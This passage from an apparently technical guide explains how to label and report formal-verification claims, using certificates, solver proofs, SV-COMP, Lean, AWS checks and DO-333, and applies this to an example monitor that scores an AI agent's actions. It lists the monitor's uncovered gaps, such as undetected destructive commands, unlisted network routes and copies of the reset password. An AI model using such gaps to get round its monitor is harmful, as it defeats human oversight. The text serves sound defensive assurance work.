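| Verus, used to develop Sundance | 99.8% | 91.8% | 83.0% |
| Verus, new projects | 99.8% | 97.7% | 90.2% |
| F*, another verification language | 97.8% | 97.7% | 56.7% |

The comparison favours Z3 because the queries come from projects that developers had already verified with it. Sundance has only 13,612 lines of code, and a separate tool confirmed all but one of its proofs and timed out on the other. That tool can pass steps about arithmetic and other theories to another SMT solver, so the check may still depend on a solver, though for smaller problems.

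Shah and colleagues report that program verifiers do not check solver proofs in practice. For a monitor with a few linear rules, checking the result with a second solver is probably enough. Proof certificates make more sense when a wrong *unsat* would have serious consequences or the query uses less common features.

### Certificates for neural-network verifiers

Network verifiers particularly need certificates because they usually compute with floating-point numbers, so rounding errors as well as ordinary bugs can lead to a false proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to shorten proofs in a format that Isac and others introduced earlier. The format records the verifier's case splits as a tree, with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch.

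For the network with two ReLU units, whose output f is always at least 2.52, the certificate can follow the hand proof. It records that the second unit is always active and splits on whether the first is. The active branch needs the multipliers 3 for x₁ ≥ 0.7 and 1 for x₂ ≥ 0.45. The inactive branch needs 4/3 for 3x₂ ≥ 2x₁ and 11/3 for x₁ ≥ 0.7. A checker that uses exact arithmetic can confirm from these numbers that both branches contradict f < 2.52, without relying on the verifier's rounded arithmetic. The certificate does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

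The tree can double in size with each additional split, and verifiers record many intermediate facts that the final proof never uses. Isac and colleagues work backwards from the contradictions and delete the unused facts. The best version of their method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to verification time.

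## Reporting what was proved and how

If a release note calls the example monitor "formally verified", the reader still needs to know which object the proof is about, which property it establishes, which inputs or runs it covers, and which method produced it. If the note omits any of these facts, the reader will probably assume something more favourable than the truth.

Readers need to know whether a result is about a formula, a Python function or the whole running system, because rounding can make a property of the formula false for the function. They also need the exact property, since "the alarm works" might mean that it turns on after two high scores, that it stays on, or that somebody answers it. They need the range covered because a property that holds for six steps can fail at the seventh, as it did for the mistyped running average. Finally, they need the method, because a solver proof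 can rely on a wrong translation of the code, while a test suite runs the real code but may miss an input.

### Seven status labels

A proof status is a label for how a claim is supported. Seven labels are enough for a monitor:

| Status | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Proved for all inputs | the property holds for every allowed input, or in runs of any length | *unsat* for the negated property and *sat* for the assumptions alone, an inductive invariant, or a theorem that a proof checker accepts |
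| Proved up to a bound | it holds in every case within a stated limit | the same kind of evidence, plus the limit |
| Argued from structure | it follows from types, isolation or wiring | a written argument, with evidence for each premise |
| Tested | it held in recorded trials, or at a measured rate | the trials, the way someone chose them, and the results |
| Assumed | the team relies on it without evidence | the name of the person who accepted it, and the reason |
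| Undecided | nobody has settled it | any attempts so far, including time limits |
| Refuted | it is false | a counterexample that also fails on the real code |

A counterexample refutes a claim of any status, but only after someone has replayed it. If the replay fails, the claim is undecided, because the fault may be in the encoding. A failed step query also leaves a claim undecided, since its counterexample may start from a state that no run reaches. When a bug is fixed, the claim about the old version keeps its status, and the same claim about the new version is undecided until someone reruns the queries.

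An inductive invariant, or a proof that the bound covers every reachable state, extends a claim from "proved up to a bound" to "proved for all inputs". Testing can do this only if it covers every possible input, which is sometimes feasible. For example, if a result depends on five controls, each scored from 0 to 3, there are only 1,024 combinations to test.

A structural argument weakens when the evidence for its premises no longer holds. For example, if nobody has checked the firewall since it was last changed, a claim that depends on the firewall is only assumed.

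The labels describe the kind of evidence for a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) compared several methods on CIV-Bench, a collection of 832 clinical rule sets and state machines with known answers, of which 612 violated a safety property. An SMT solver and the language model GPT-5.5 each found all 612 violations with no false alarms, while testing each item on 1,000 random inputs missed 43. GPT-5.5's answers count only as "tested" because its perfect record on these items does not rule out a mistake on another.

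### What to record for each claim

A label is useful only if a reader can check what is behind it. Each entry should record:

- the exact property, as a formula and in plain words
- the version of the code or model, including its weights and thresholds
- the assumptions, each with its own status
- the solver's version, options and time limit
- the solver's answer, including any *unknown*
- the bound, if there is one
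- the certificate or invariant, if there is one, and the program that checked it
- the trusted base
- what the claim excludes
- the changes that require a rerun

For the bound on the example score, the entry might look like this, with an invented version number and time limit:

```
Property:      0 <= s <= 1 for p and a in [0,1], r in {0,1}
Status:        proved for all inputs
Object:        hand-written formula for level(), version 1.4
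Assumptions:   level() rejects p or a outside [0,1] (tested)
Solver:        Z3 5.4.1, default options, 10-second limit
Answers:       unsat; assumptions alone: sat
Bound:         none
Certificate:   none; cvc5 also returns unsat
Trusted base:  the solvers, the translation, Python
Excludes:      rounding, accuracy of the detector
Rerun after:   a change to the weights, range check,
               translation or solver
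```

Huang and colleagues follow a similar practice for their risk evaluator. Each assessment report includes an identifier for the policy and a hash of its configuration, so an auditor can tell which rules produced the result. They also list the versions of the attack catalogue and of the five projects they assessed, but the entry for the cassava example is blank. People can easily leave such gaps when they fill in records by hand, so the script that runs the queries should also write the record.

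A report should state the solver's time limit because a result of *unknown* after ten seconds is weaker evidence of difficulty than the same result after an hour. SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, gives every tool 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. In *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, Beyer and Strejček (2026) also list permanent archives of the tools, tasks and results so that others can repeat the runs.

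### What existing schemes distinguish and what they hide

SV-COMP has one of the simplest reporting schemes, in which a tool answers True, False or Unknown. Unknown includes crashes and timeouts, according to SV-COMP's *Call for Participation*. In many categories a True must come with a correctness witness, a file that helps another program check the answer. *SV-LIB 1.0* (2025), which defines a common format for verification tasks, lets a witness supply inductive invariants, so the checker does not have to find them. If an answer is right but no checker confirms its witness, Beyer and Strejček classify it as "correct-unconfirmed", and it earns no points.

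A verdict of True can still rest on very different evidence. In the C categories for arrays, floating-point numbers and heap memory, the competition supports no correctness witnesses for its main safety property, and a True counts as correct if it matches the known answer. A C version of the example monitor would use floating-point numbers, and its developers would have no known answer to compare against. Even where witnesses exist, checking them has known limitations, according to *ESBMC*.

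The three classes of evidence proposed with CIV-Bench are a proof over the whole input space, a counterexample that replays, and an explicit abstention. The study showed why abstention is needed when the verifier briefly reported a timeout as "holds", a mistake found by comparing its results with the known answers. But the classes don't separate bounded proofs from unbounded ones. For rules that span several medical visits, the verifier uses bounded model checking and then makes a time-limited attempt at k-induction, so readers also need to know which of the two succeeded.

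Shashank's Formal Context Protocol separates conformance, whether the program satisfies a formula, from fidelity, whether the formula means what the requirement means. The top level, ASSURED, requires that two proof engines agree, that the rule applies in at least one case, that the assumptions do not restrict the system itself, and that an independent reading of the requirement is equivalent to the first. If the proof succeeds but another reading differs, the level is PROVED-DISPUTED, and the report includes an example on which the readings disagree. A rule that conflicts with other rules is PROVED-CONFLICTED, and one that never applies is VACUOUS.

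These levels are the most informative of any scheme here, but some of the names can mislead. For code, "certified" means that a requirement held on a large, finite set of chosen inputs and passed the checks on how it was interpreted. "Proved" means that it also holds for all inputs, though many people would expect "certified" to be the stronger word. With either label, both readers of the requirement may still have misread it in the same way, as happened with the gift-card bonus.

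Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, three standard axioms are harmless. `sorryAx` means that part of the proof is missing, and a name containing `_native` means that the proof relies on compiled code. Any other axiom is an extra assumption that somebody added. The list can reveal gaps that Lean's editor does not show, because the editor marks a theorem as proved even when it depends on another theorem whose proof is unfinished.

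Lean's list of axioms does not include assumptions written into the theorem itself. Pechersky and Rute (2022) discuss a theorem that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes that 3 = 4. Lean reports no axioms for it, so only someone who reads the statement will notice that the proof is vacuous. The Lean Language Reference treats unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a stricter tool, `comparator`. It checks that the theorem exactly matches a trusted statement, including every definition it uses. A person still has to decide whether the trusted statement is the right one.

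Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a language model's answer with rules taken from a company's documents. Several language models translate the answer into formulas, and an SMT solver compares the result with the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists seven types of finding:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| VALID | the claims follow from the premises and rules |
| INVALID | the claims contradict them |
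| SATISFIABLE | the claims could be true or false, depending on facts not given |
| IMPOSSIBLE | the premises or rules contradict one another |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | the translations disagree |
| TOO_COMPLEX | the input exceeds what the service can process |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | some or all of the input has no translation |

The IMPOSSIBLE type is especially useful because it flags contradictory premises, which a simpler tool might report as a successful proof. VALID covers only the parts of the text that the service translated. AWS gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the claim may be labelled VALID. The finding should list the fake note as untranslated, but an application that reads only the label would miss it.

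AWS tells startups in *Prove It, Part 2* that the result "is a proof", and also reports that over 99% of VALID findings were correct on one question-answering benchmark. Under the seven status labels, the solver's step is proved if the translation is right, and the service as a whole is tested.

In aviation, RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), known as DO-333, sets rules for using proofs to certify aircraft software, rather than labels for the results. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) describes the proposals for it. An analysis counts as formal only if it never declares a property true when it may be false. Engineers must still test the software, verify every assumption, and show that each formula is conservative, meaning that any program satisfying it also satisfies the written requirement.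 If the proof is about source code, they must also show that the proved properties hold for the compiled code.

These requirements cover the translation and compilation steps that a solver's answer does not cover. But the proposals do not require engineers to formalise all of the requirements, so readers cannot tell which ones have proofs just from a statement that a project followed DO-333. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller apply theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to the same flight-guidance system. Abstract interpretation analyses a simplified version of the program that includes all its possible behaviour. They present the results as examples of evidence, not as a complete certification.

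### The example monitor, claim by claim

The table below lists the status of eleven claims about the example monitor. It uses the corrected version of `level`, with the extra rule that raises a low level to medium when p is at least 0.62. We assume the team has done the calibration and the access checks.

| Claim | Status | Evidence | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is between 0 and 1 | proved for all inputs | SMT query over the reals | rounding |
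| Every allowed input gets exactly one level | proved for all inputs | SMT queries over the reals | how other code handles exceptions |
| Raising p, r or a never lowers the level | proved for all inputs | SMT query on pairs of inputs | ordinary actions that dilute a |
| The anomaly rate is between 0 and 1 | proved for 1 to 20 recent actions | one case per list length | empty and longer lists |
| If a sigmoid produces p, a high level needs the rule flag | undecided | dReal returned *δ-sat* at δ = 0.001 | sigmoid inputs beyond −10 to 10 |
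| The alarm stays on until a reset | proved for runs of any length | induction | crashes and restarts |
| Only a person can reset the alarm | argued from structure | the agent's account cannot read the password | copies of the password elsewhere |
| Every action reaches the monitor | argued from structure | one gateway makes all outside connections | routes that nobody has listed |
| Every destructive command gets p ≥ 0.8 | refuted | ten of 199 sample commands scored 0.62 or less | |
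| New destructive commands resemble the sample | assumed | none | attackers, updates to the agent |
| The monitor detects harmful actions | tested for destructive commands only | a miss rate of at most 5% on average, from the same 199 commands | all other kinds of harm |

The detector's contract was originally that every destructive command gets p ≥ 0.8. The calibration sample refuted this. The solver's proof is conditional on the contract, so it is still correct, but it no longer supports any claim about all destructive commands.

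Running dReal again with a smaller δ should easily settle the undecided claim, but no amount of additional solver time would prove that the monitor "detects harmful actions."

A marketing page might reduce this table to "Our formally verified monitor catches harmful agent actions." An accurate version is longer:

> Z3 proved that the scoring formula in version 1.4 gives every allowed input exactly one level, and that raising any of the three signals never lowers the level. The proofs use exact arithmetic and do not cover the detector's accuracy. Based on 199 labelled examples, the monitor should rate at most 5% of similar destructive commands as low, on average. The team has not measured other kinds of harm. The claim that every action reaches the monitor is based on a review of the system's connections.

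The longer version is less impressive, but a customer could act on it, for instance by asking for tests on data theft.

### Counts and summary labels

For the risk evaluator that Huang and colleagues verified, a result such as "302 of 302 passed" mostly reflects the size of the attack catalogue rather than coverage, since one more technique would add five successes without adding a new kind of property.

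The total also leaves out everything for which nobody wrote a query. A technique is among the 54 only if at least one of its mitigations uses one of the 15 controls that the team could observe in a public repository. Techniques that don't meet this condition are excluded rather than counted as failures or as undecided.

A count of successful proofs also cannot reveal a forgotten requirement. Testers get some warning from code coverage, because a branch that no test reaches may belong to a requirement that nobody wrote down. Brown and colleagues point out that such measures mean little for a proof, which considers every path at once. The proposals for DO-333 replace them with checks of whether the requirements specify an output for every input condition, whether any output depends on data that no requirement mentions, and whether any code is dead. In the example monitor, the second check would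 expose a threshold that depends on the running average, even if nobody had thought to require a fixed one.

Reporting how many seeded faults the properties catch is more informative than reporting that every property passed, because it shows how much the properties constrain the code. For example, all four basic properties could still pass after someone swaps the weights of p and a.

Some readers will reasonably want a single label for the whole monitor. Few customers will read eleven rows, and without an official summary they may invent a worse one. But it is hard to choose a rule for combining the rows. AWS reports the worst finding, which is sensible for one answer from a chatbot. For the table above, that rule gives "refuted", and a team could improve its label by deleting the claim about p ≥ 0.8. An average would be worse, because many easy proofs could outweigh one open route around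 the monitor.

SV-COMP awards a tool 2 points for a correct proof and deducts 32 for a wrong one, so a tool with one wrong proof for every 16 correct ones scores zero. This discourages careless claims, but it works only because the organisers know the right answers.

The meaning of a single label also depends on how strict its rule is. In the hardware study, Shashank applied several rules to the same results:

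| Requirement for acceptance | Accepted on the reference designs | Violations wrongly certified |
|---|---|---|
| one reading has a proof | 92 of 104 | 56 of 244 |
| all readings have proofs | 77 of 104 | 10 of 244 |
| the readings also agree, given every other requirement | 31 of 104 | 0 of 244 |
| the readings agree without that context | 7 of 104 | 0 of 244 |

A company could call any of these results "verified". Without the rule, a reader cannot tell which of them the word refers to.

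A team can fairly use a single label for one property of one version if it publishes the rule for awarding that label. A fair summary of a whole monitor probably needs at least four parts, one each for the scoring code, the alarm, the connections around the monitor and the detector. For the example monitor, the summary could be "Scoring formula and alarm logic proved, connections argued from structure, detection tested for destructive commands only."
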